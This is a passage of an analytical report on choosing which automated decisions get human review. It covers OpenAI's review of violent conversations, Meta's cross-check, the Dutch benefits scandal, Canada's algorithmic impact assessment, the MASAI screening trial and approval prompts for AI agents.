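An output class is the easiest category to use, because the trigger depends only on the system's answer. But it catches errors in only one direction. If every accusation of fraud goes to a person, reviewers can clear people the system wrongly accused but never see the frauds it missed. Canada's approval-only immigration tools work like an output class, since an officer handles every application that might end in refusal.

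A data class covers decisions in which the system used a particular kind of data, such as medical history or ethnic origin. European law restricts some of these decisions. A data class can miss cases where other fields carry the same information. For example, a postcode or first language may reveal a lot about ethnicity, but a trigger that looks for a field called "ethnicity" will not detect either.

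A category can be based on the person when an error would hurt some people more or the system works less well for them. The American rule on cervical smears, for instance, requires laboratories to include higher-risk patients in their rescreening. Hospitals have their patients' dates of birth, but online services often have to guess which users are children. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses signals such as behaviour to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. Adults it wrongly treats as teenagers can confirm their age through an outside verification company.

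Classes based on the subject depend most heavily on detection, because nothing in the record labels a conversation as a threat.

### Drawing up the list

Organisations usually start with the severity of harm, asking what would happen if the system got a certain kind of case wrong and nobody noticed. The answer can justify sending a whole category to human review before any error has occurred, which matters for harms too rare to show up in an audit.

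Some categories are on the list because of the law. US law requires online services that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a national clearing house. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. The reporting requirement doesn't by itself require a person to review each case.

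Past errors and complaints show where a system has failed, but many problems never lead to a complaint, as with Pinterest's user reports. A list of these categories based on complaints alone would give the most protection to people who know how to complain.

Error rates by group from random audits are better evidence, but the groups are often small. Suppose an audit of 1,000 decisions finds an error rate of 1% overall and 3 errors among the 60 decisions about applicants who wrote in a minority language. That group's error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. The sensible next step is to audit the group more heavily for a month or two before making it a category that always goes to a person.

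Experts make judgements where data is lacking. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that mental health and behavioural experts help the company assess difficult cases of possible violence. Such judgements are hard to check at the time. An organisation should therefore record why each class of case always goes to a person, so that the reason can be rejected if later evidence contradicts it.

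Adding a category to the mandatory review list is easier than removing one. After a bad error, a manager can add the category the same day, and few people will object. Whoever removes it later risks being blamed for the next error. Lists therefore tend to grow until reviewers have to hurry through their cases. One remedy is to give every category a named owner and an expiry date, so that someone has to decide to keep it.

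Review results can help an organisation decide whether a person still needs to check every case in a category. If 600 consecutive reviews find no errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 0.5%. The reviews need to be blind, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would produce the same record. The organisation can then review perhaps 20% of cases, chosen at random, and return to 100% if errors appear or the software changes. A clean record is a weaker reason to end full review in a category where a single error could kill someone.

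### Finding the cases

A rule that sends every case in a class to a person can only act on cases that the software recognises as belonging to that class. Suppose 500 of 100,000 cases belong to the class, and a detector finds 90% of them with 10% precision, meaning that one in ten flagged cases belongs to the class. The detector sends 4,500 cases to review, including 450 that belong to the class, and misses the other 50.

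A 1% random audit of the remaining 95,500 cases would cover 955 cases and find an average of 0.5 missed cases. About 60% of the time, it would find none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the operator would need to audit 5.8% of the remainder, or about 5,550 cases, which is more than the detector sends to review.

Sampling the higher-scoring cases more heavily works better. If 40 of the 50 missed cases are among the 5,000 with the next-highest detector scores, 955 audits there would find seven or eight of them. Some audits must still cover the other 90,500 cases, since the detector may have given a few members of the class very low scores.

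The operator could also make the detector more sensitive. Suppose it then finds 95% of the class, but with 5% precision. It would send 9,500 cases to review, 5,000 more than before, and find 25 more members of the class. Each of those 25 would take 200 reviews to find, compared with 10 for each of the first 450.

When a class is rarer, a larger share of the flags are wrong. This detector wrongly flags about 4% of the cases outside the class. If only 50 cases in 100,000 belonged to the class, it would flag about 4,100, and only 45 of those flags (1.1%) would be correct. People planning an attack are presumably much rarer than that among a chatbot's users.

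Companies sometimes learn from outside events that they missed a case. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) describes a soldier who died when his vehicle exploded in Las Vegas, injuring seven bystanders. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive material five days earlier. An OpenAI investigator looked for his conversations only after police had identified him.

### Meta's cross-check lists

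Meta's cross-check programme gives some posts on Facebook and Instagram an additional review before the company removes them. The scale of Meta's moderation is a good argument for this review. TipRanks' *Meta’s Oversight Board criticizes cross-check program* cites a figure of about 100 million attempts a day to enforce the content rules, so even at 99% accuracy, Meta would make a million mistakes daily.

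The dispute was about who got the additional review. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, the programme shielded celebrities, politicians and other prominent users from automated moderation, and documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed showed that it covered millions of accounts. In 2019, it stopped moderators from removing nude photographs of a woman after the footballer Neymar posted them, although they broke Meta's rules on intimate images. Lincoln Daily News' *Meta Oversight Board calls for overhaul of controversial 'cross-check' system for VIPs* recounts that case from a Wall Street Journal investigation.

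In September 2021, Facebook's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* asked the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up to judge its moderation, for advice on the criteria for choosing what gets a second review. In December 2022, the Board accepted that Meta needed a way to prevent mistakes but concluded that the company had built cross-check largely to satisfy business interests. Posts from listed users stayed up during the review, which took more than five days on average. Meta had not tracked whether cross-check led to more accurate decisions than its ordinary process, so it could not show that the system achieved its stated purpose.

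Such a delay usually harms the person waiting for a decision. In the Neymar case, it harmed the woman in the photographs and benefited the man who posted them. The Board made 32 recommendations, including hiding the most harmful posts while they await a second review. It also wanted public criteria for inclusion, separate treatment of business partners and people whose speech matters to human rights, and the removal of users who repeatedly break the rules. In 2023, Meta agreed to adopt most of the recommendations at least in part. The list-based part of the programme still exists, and Meta has called it Secondary Sensitive Entity Review since April 2024.

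### Flagged conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI sends conversations that suggest violence against others to human reviewers because of their subject. According to its April 2026 account of the process, automated tools flag a conversation or an account, and a trained reviewer reads the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules that leads to a ban, or pass it on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. The company tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A person judges whether a case meets that threshold, which is much higher than the one the automated tools use to flag it.

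OpenAI handles self-harm differently. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Full human review would also be very expensive. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users, some 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. At five minutes each, reviewing one conversation per person would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers. ChatGPT instead directs users to helplines and other support. OpenAI may also alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if its software and human reviewers detect signs that the teenager is in acute distress.

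#### The Tumbler Ridge dispute

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a report to the police. The company did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required for a referral.

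OpenAI has since loosened the criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed a second account, which the system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI found it only after the attacker's name became public. She promised that the company would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated detectors use.

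For the first account, the detector and the trigger worked, and a person reviewed the case eight months before the attack. The dispute is over what should have happened next. On 21 September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. Sharma (2026), who read the complaint, reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that it alleges reviewers recommended telling the police and the company's leaders declined. The claim relies on a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist's duty to warn, which no court has yet applied to an AI company. None of the allegations has been tested in court. According to a column by Jung (2026), a South Korean lawyer, OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but fell short of the higher standard for a referral, and denies that a particular executive took part in the decision.

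Outsiders can't yet tell whether the old threshold was too high or staff misapplied it. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the conversations with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*), but his apology doesn't settle whether OpenAI is legally liable.

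#### Where to set the threshold

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposed lower thresholds soon after the attack. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that they would expose innocent users to police investigations and encourage companies to watch what everyone writes. He would first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of reports they make each year.

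ChatGPT's size supports his worry about false alarms, since it had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If reviewers and software together wrongly referred one in 100,000 of those users to the police each week, that would be 8,000 mistaken reports. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so its present threshold produces far fewer.

The number of referrals alone isn't enough to judge the policy, as two of the known cases show. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a Florida man who gave ChatGPT a date and a detailed plan. Police arrested him after OpenAI's report, and he received eight years of probation. Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held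 him for 54 days and released him with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots. Rijo notes that the company hasn't published how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Outsiders would need those outcomes to calculate the precision of the referrals, and a sample of the dismissed cases to estimate how many threats the reviewers miss. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027 but hasn't committed to particular figures.

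In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end conversations automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause a user's account after this happens several times. Automatic ending is faster than human review, but it may end a novelist's or a frightened person's conversation before anyone has read it.

Jung points out that a company that searches for dangerous conversations may take on more legal responsibility than one that never looks. If courts agree, setting up a sensitive class will create a liability for whoever does it. Jung advises settling in advance who decides after a flag and by what criteria, and keeping a record of the reasons that nobody can alter.

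### When the review does the harm

A review burdens the person under review, even if it ends in their favour. A stranger reads their private messages, or they have to send identity documents or wait longer than others for a decision. In the detector example, 4,050 of the 4,500 people in the queue did not belong there. If the class is "possible fraud", every official who later opens the file may also see the person as a suspect.

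The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-known example. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs. From 2013, it used a model trained on past applications to score the risk that new ones were incorrect. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

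Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that when the model gave a family a high score, the official who did the manual check was not told why. The authority could stop payments during the investigation, and parents often could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead to a demand to repay a full year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

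The model caused only part of this. Investigators also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because the parents used the same childminding agency. The demands for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the law that the courts upheld for years. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state began paying wronged parents at least €30,000 each.

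Human review did not protect these parents, and for many it was the first step towards losing the money. The official knew that a file had been marked high-risk but not why, so he or she had a suspicion but no specific claim to test. Blind review avoids this by not telling reviewers that a file was flagged. If reviewers have to know about the flag, they should also get the reason for it, so that they can check whether it is right.

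Such a model can also reinforce its own mistakes. If officials check foreign applicants more often, they will find more errors among them, even if all applicants make errors equally often. A model trained on the results may then send even more foreign applicants for checks. Random audits provide training data without this bias.

### Making review less of a burden

It is better to keep the manual check but separate it from the penalty. An agency can keep paying until a reviewer has found something wrong and the parent has had a chance to respond. It will lose some money to fraudulent claims in the meantime, but that loss is known and limited. Removing the check would not have solved the problem, because the model's scores would then have taken effect without human review.

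Adding random cases to the queue also helps. Selection is then weaker evidence about a person, and reviewers can use the random cases to check whether the targeting is worth its burden. If they find errors in 10% of the flagged files and 9% of the random ones, the targeting singles people out for almost no benefit.

An organisation can also choose a category to protect the people in it. If every proposal to stop a family's benefit goes to a person, the reviewer's job is to find reasons why the system might be wrong before its conclusion does any damage. A category such as "applications that look fraudulent" also sends cases to a reviewer, but it selects people for suspicion.

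#### Measuring unequal burdens

None of these measures shows whether a detector burdens some groups more than others. Suppose the detector's 4,500 flagged cases come from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Sent to review | 3,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Really in the class | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| Reviewed needlessly | 2,580 | 1,470 | 4,050 |
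| Needless reviews as a share of all cases | 2.9% | 14.7% | 4.1% |

People in group B are five times as likely to face a needless review. An operator that sees only the last column can't discover this, and filling in the first two requires knowing who belongs to which group. If the groups are ethnic, privacy law and public opinion discourage organisations from collecting that information. The Dutch parents had good reason to object to a tax authority that kept lists of nationalities. But deleting the nationality field would not make a model fair, because the model could still use income, address or family size as proxies. Deleting it would also make the unfairness harder to detect.

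An agency can have its selections checked for bias without holding sensitive data itself if a separate body holds the data and releases only totals. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile used the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address, but not the student's origin. In 2024, the non-profit Algorithm Audit obtained aggregate figures on migration background from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. The figures showed that DUO had selected students with a non-European background far more often than others, and DUO did not need a list of its students' origins for the check.

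Smaller organisations rarely have a national statistics office to help them. They can ask a random sample of people to volunteer their ethnicity, and keep the answers from anyone who decides cases. But people who distrust the organisation may be the least willing to answer, and may also be the ones it has treated worst. Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses avoids asking, but it assigns people an identity they never gave and may not recognise.

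## Review triggered by the stakes of a decision

A rule that sends a whole category of cases to a person, such as "possible fraud", treats a $30 claim the same as a $300,000 one. An organisation can instead estimate what an error in each decision would cost and review the decisions where a check is likely to save more than it costs.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an automated decision is wrong, L the loss if the error stands, c the chance that a reviewer catches and corrects it, and R the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the organisation pays R and the error survives with probability p(1 − c), so the expected cost is R + p(1 − c)L. Review is cheaper when R + p(1 − c)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

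p × L × c > R

Suppose a review costs $8 and reviewers catch 70% of errors.

| Decision | Loss from an error | Chance of error | Expected saving from review | Break-even chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $200 | 5% | $7 | 5.7% |
| Insurance claim | $50,000 | 0.5% | $175 | 0.023% |

The claim is worth reviewing and the refund is not. A confidence threshold would pick the refund first, because the system is ten times as likely to be wrong about it. The last column, R/(cL), is the chance of error at which a review breaks even, which is one in 4,375 for the claim.

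The formula leaves out the harm reviewers do. If they wrongly change one in 100 of the correct $50,000 decisions, and each mistake also costs $50,000, the expected damage is about $500 per review, nearly three times the saving. Reviewing these claims saves money only if reviewers wrongly change fewer than about one in 300 correct decisions. An organisation can reduce the damage by requiring a second person to approve any change to a large decision. Reviewing decisions before they take effect also makes people wait, and R should include the cost of that wait.

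### Where the cost rule fails

The rule works only if every loss has a price, and some losses have no agreed price. An agency could put a figure on wrongful detention, since courts award money for it, but it would then stop reviewing detentions whenever reviewers became expensive enough, which few people would accept. For such losses, organisations usually decide in advance which decisions must be reviewed and then find the staff.

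Another difficulty is that the organisation doing the calculation may not bear the loss. Suppose 4% of an agency's automatic benefit refusals are wrong. A wrongly refused family loses $3,000 through missed rent and debt, while the agency loses an average of $20 because few families appeal. If the agency counts only its own loss, a review saves 0.04 × $20 × 0.7, or 56 cents, which is less than the $8 it costs. If it counts the family's loss, the review saves $84. The agency can apply the formula correctly and still neglect the people it serves, so someone has to decide beforehand whose losses to count.

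Expected values also suit losses that average out over many decisions. A 50% chance of losing $200 and a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $100, but only the second could bankrupt the firm, so the firm has good reason to pay far more than $100 to avoid that risk.

The rule is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because it depends on very small error rates there. To skip review of the $50,000 claims, the operator would need to know that fewer than one in 4,375 is wrong. By the rule of three, the operator would have to audit about 13,100 of them and find no errors. A $1 million decision would require about 262,500 audits, which is probably more decisions of that size than the organisation will ever make. A confidence score of 0.9999 can't replace these audits unless someone has checked that scores that high are accurate.

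A cautious operator can use the upper limit on the error rate instead of the best estimate. After 300 clean audits, that limit is about 1%, and a review pays for itself when the loss from an error would exceed about $1,140. More clean audits would raise this dollar threshold and free reviewers for other work.

### Proxies for a loss nobody has measured

Few organisations calculate L for each decision. Most instead use features that software can read from the file, such as the amount of money involved, and send decisions above some limit to a person.

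The amount of money involved is the easiest measure of the stakes to use. However, a claimant who learns that people review every claim above $5,000 can submit two claims for $4,900 instead of one for $9,800, so the limit should apply to each claimant's total over a period. The same sum also matters more to some people than to others. A $300 error may be trivial to a company but leave a pensioner unable to pay for heating.

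Reversible errors usually do less damage, but someone has to notice them in time to reverse them. An applicant who is wrongly refused a visa to attend a wedding can reapply, but the wedding may be over by then. A bank can recall a mistaken payment for a few hours or days, after which the money may be gone. An organisation should therefore ask how long an error would normally go unnoticed, as well as whether its software can undo it.

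A criterion based on how long effects last catches decisions whose effects build up, such as a wrong entry in a credit file that raises the cost of every later loan. It can miss short but severe harms, such as those from a day without insulin.

The number of people affected is most useful as a trigger for review when the decision is about a rule. A pricing change that overcharges 100,000 customers by $5 each costs them $500,000 in total, yet no single bill would reach a monetary limit for review. One person can review the change before it takes effect, and this is much less work than checking the bills.

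### Reviewing refusals but not approvals

Organisations can also use the outcome of a decision as a proxy for its stakes. Many, including Canada's immigration department, let software approve cases but require a person to make any refusal.

A wrong refusal usually harms a particular person, who may be poor, frightened or unaware of the right to appeal, whereas the cost of a wrong approval often falls on a large organisation that can absorb it. Many programmes also refuse fewer applications than they approve, so they can afford to review the refusals. Suppose 2% of a system's approvals and 10% of its refusals are wrong, and that a wrong approval costs $1,000 and a wrong refusal $5,000. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, reviewing a refusal saves $350 on average and reviewing an approval saves $14, so a programme that can review only some decisions would save more by starting with the refusals.

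But at $8 a review, the approvals are worth reviewing too, unless the loss from a wrong approval is below about $570. The case for leaving approvals unreviewed therefore depends on wrong approvals doing little harm, which is not always true. A wrongly approved gun licence or childminder's registration endangers people other than the applicant. Where places are limited, each wrong approval also takes a place from someone who qualified.

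People who benefit from a wrong approval don't complain, so an organisation that reviews only refusals still needs random audits of its approvals. Mixing the audited files into the ordinary queue also lets officers see some routine applications, which they might otherwise forget how to recognise.

An organisation that exempts approvals from human review also has to define what counts as a refusal. Software can grant half of what someone asked for, demand another document or leave a file at the bottom of a queue. None of these is labelled a refusal, but an applicant who gives up after six months has lost as much as one who was formally refused. A sensible trigger for review covers any outcome that gives people less than they applied for and any delay beyond a set limit.

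In medicine, false reassurance is often more dangerous than a false alarm. A false alarm at a cancer screening leads to further tests and some anxious weeks, while a false all-clear can be fatal. A hospital that copied the immigration rule and had people check only the bad news would miss the more dangerous errors.

### Canada's scoring system

Canada's federal government combines many such proxies into a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, launched its directive on automated decisions in 2019. The directive and its scoring tool were updated on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

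According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 institutions and covers even systems that only help an officer, for example by summarising a file or sorting applications by complexity. It does not cover national security systems or software that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute.

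#### From answers to an impact level

A department fills in a questionnaire at the start of a project and again before launch, then publishes the final results. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
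| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the wording of the questions. Officials rate how reversible a decision's effects are on a four-step scale from "reversible" to "irreversible", and how long they last on another from "brief" to "perpetual". They also rate the possible effects on rights, dignity, health and income, and the harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. Other questions are about the technology, such as whether the algorithm is hard to explain and how many sources its data come from.

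Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures to reduce the risk. A department that earns at least 80% of those points gets 15% taken off its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system may |
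| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | The system may |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, permanent | A person |

The last column follows the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft for the 2025 amendment, kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV, the two highest. It added that people should review the system's output for accuracy and be able to override it, and that departments should record overrides. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), published in November, still says a human must make the final decision at those levels.

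A hypothetical benefits system that scores 98 of the 169 points, or 58%, is at Level III, so an official must make every final decision. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the system's score falls by 15% to 83.3, or 49%. That puts it at Level II, where it may decide on its own. Some of the measures that earn those points, such as checks on data quality, may make errors less likely, but others, such as consultations, do little to reduce the harm that a wrong refusal causes a family.

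The questions about the decision and its impact are worth at most 60 points, or 36% of the total. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them would still be at Level II unless it scored about 26 more points elsewhere. The other areas add up to 64%, enough for Level III with no points for impact. The total is a poor measure of how much harm an error would do, though it may be a reasonable way to rate the risk of a whole project.

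The level also applies to a whole system rather than to individual cases. If a programme makes one payment of $200 and another of $50,000, the directive requires a human final decision for both or for neither, unless the department adds its own rule. The cost rule could treat the two payments differently.

#### Can departments score themselves reliably?

The department that wants to launch a system also answers the impact assessment's questions about it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, observes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. The incentives here favour a low score. Under the 2023 text, a Level III system needed approval from the department's top official, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

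The instructions also lower scores because officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, whereas a cautious scoring system would require the highest. As a result, a department that has investigated its system less thoroughly can end up with a lower level.

Outside experts might catch a score that is too low, but the reviews covered by the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* are compulsory only from Level II upwards. A system wrongly placed at Level I therefore need not undergo the review that could have found the mistake, much as a confidently wrong answer gets past a confidence threshold.

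Published scores are hard to compare. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment insurance system, a score of 30 led to Level I, but another employment insurance system scored 27 and was placed at Level II. The most likely explanation is that the two assessments used versions of the questionnaire with different maximum scores. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that the designers have changed the scoring algorithm over the years. A third Government of Canada assessment reduced a risk score of 54 to 46, which fits the 15% deduction, and placed the system at Level II.

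Das and colleagues found that the immigration department had placed its visitor visa tool at Level II and rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the tool can approve applications but not refuse them. Applicants described much larger effects from the visa process. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but they had already been refused once, and she worried that another refusal would hurt their chances later. The department rated what the tool adds to a process in which officers make every refusal, while applicants experienced the whole process, including its delays. Two honest assessors could therefore score the same system differently, depending on which effects they attribute to it.

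Earlier versions of the Canadian assessment left even more to opinion. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised one completed assessment for opening with yes-or-no questions that seemed subjective, including "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", and giving no room to elaborate. The 2025 wording drops that question and often requires a written explanation. According to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page, the Secretariat has also written guidance to make answers more consistent. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each assessment. A written explanation makes a doubtful answer easier to challenge, but another team might still have answered differently.

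Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested the Canadian form and two others with 38 students. Teams had up to 80 minutes to assess an imaginary AI video-chat product. Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect, and several named new concerns that their form had raised, such as the effect on children. The study did not measure whether separate teams reached the same score, and students playing roles are a weak guide to how officials who know their own programme would use the forms.

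Johnson and Heidari also noted that all three forms had come out without any public evaluation of how well they worked. In a simple test, two teams, one of them from outside the department, would score the same 30 or 40 systems without seeing each other's answers, and the Secretariat would publish how often their levels matched. Disagreements between Levels II and III would matter most, because that boundary determines whether a person has to make the final decision. Without such a test, a self-scored Level I or II is weak evidence that a system can do without human review, though a self-scored Level III is still a good reason for it.

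### A second reader for the riskiest mammograms

Scores can also determine how much human attention a case gets. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed a second reader. It randomly assigned women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

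The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes a rule under which one radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9 and two read each one scored 10. The score measured how likely cancer was, not how unsure the software was, so the second radiologist often read images that the software had rated clearly suspicious. A missed cancer is about equally serious in any woman but more likely among examinations with high scores, so a second reading has a higher expected value there.

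*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the interim results for the first 80,033 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports the later detection figures.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, interim | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, later analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |
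| Women recalled for more tests, interim | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives, interim | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In the interim analysis, the difference in cancer detection narrowly missed statistical significance. In the later analysis, radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. That is about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so roughly one examination in eight got a second reader.

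Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more does not by itself show that screening has improved. The panel sees a sign of real benefit in the fact that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. A stronger test is the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, because they include the cancers that readers missed. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a set margin. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

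There is good evidence that a programme like Sweden's can drop most second readings without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence on why detection rose. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software in MASAI also gave radiologists decision support while they read. The increase in detection may be due to this support, to the choice of who got a second reader, or to both, so a clinic that adopted only the sorting rule could not count on the same gain.

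In the Norwegian study of Transpara versions, version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. More than half of the women with interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader under the MASAI rule. Some of those tumours were probably not visible yet, so a second reader would not have helped. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists already find at screening, but the share for interval cancers was almost unchanged at 44.5%.

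### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, sending emails or making purchases. It may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, and most will be trivial, but one might delete a customer database. Developers commonly have the agent stop before a high-stakes action and show the user what it is about to do. They usually judge the stakes by whether the action can be undone.

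The software that runs the agent can apply this trigger without using the model's confidence, because it receives each action before carrying it out. Reading a file needs no approval. Editing one is usually safe if the system keeps the old version. Sending a message, paying a bill, publishing a page or deleting the only copy of something should normally wait for a person's approval. Enforcing the rule in ordinary software is safer than relying on the model to request review, because a model that has misinterpreted the task may also misjudge the danger.

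Sorting actions by type works only roughly. The same command tool can list files or erase them, so the rule has to depend on the command itself. Several harmless-looking steps can also combine to have a serious effect. An agent might edit a settings file, which is easy to undo, and an automatic process might then apply the new settings to every customer's account overnight. The last chance to stop the effect may come several steps before the damage, so approval has to happen before then.

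#### Too many requests

If an agent asks for approval of every action, the user soon stops reading the requests. Suppose ten employees each use an agent that takes 200 actions a day. Ten of those 200 are hard to undo, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. Over 100 working days, the agents take 200,000 actions, of which 200 are harmful, including ten that are hard to undo. Assume people catch 20% of the harmful actions they review when they must approve every action, and 70% when they approve only those that are hard to undo.

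| Rule | Approval requests | Time at ten seconds each | Harmful actions caught | Hard-to-undo harms caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 200,000 | 556 hours | 40 of 200 | 2 of 10 |
| Ask only about actions that are hard to undo | 10,000 | 28 hours | 7 of 200 | 7 of 10 |

The first rule, which asks about everything, catches more harmful actions in total, but the second catches more of the hard-to-undo ones and takes a twentieth of the time. This result depends on the assumed catch rates. If people stayed equally alert under both rules, the first would catch just as many hard-to-undo harms and more reversible ones, and its only drawback would be the time it takes. The second rule leaves 190 reversible errors for someone to find and undo later, so it needs good logs and backups.

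Users who tire of approval requests tend to find ways around them. Coding agents often let people approve a type of action permanently or turn the requests off. A permanent approval for a harmless command in a test project may later cover a dangerous one in a live system. Approvals that expire at the end of a task, or apply only to one folder, limit this risk.

Developers can also reduce the need for approval by making more actions reversible. An agent can write a draft instead of sending an email, move files to a recycling bin, or work in a sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the system. A spending limit similarly reduces the need to approve each purchase. The user can then review the finished work once instead of approving 200 separate steps.

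The requests that remain should be worth a person's time and include enough information to judge them. Most people learn very little from "Allow this command?" followed by a line of code, but "This will permanently delete 4,312 customer records, and there is no backup" gives them a reason to stop. The software should determine those facts itself where possible, because a description written by the agent will repeat any misunderstanding the agent has.

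Agents also complicate rules written for single decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an institution using agents under Canada's directive needs a way to apply the directive's conditions to them. An agent handling a benefit claim might request a document, wait two weeks, record that the applicant did not reply and close the file. The applicant has then lost the benefit, though an official may never see anything labelled a decision. For a Level III system, an official would have to make the final decision before the agent closes the file, and would need to see whether the request reached the applicant.

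## European and British law on human involvement

Some decisions go to a person because the law requires it, even if an error would do little harm. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated" under data protection law, and that if it does, the organisation may have to offer the affected person a human review.

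European and British laws require a person at different points:

| What the law demands | Examples | Decisions a person looks at |
|---|---|---|
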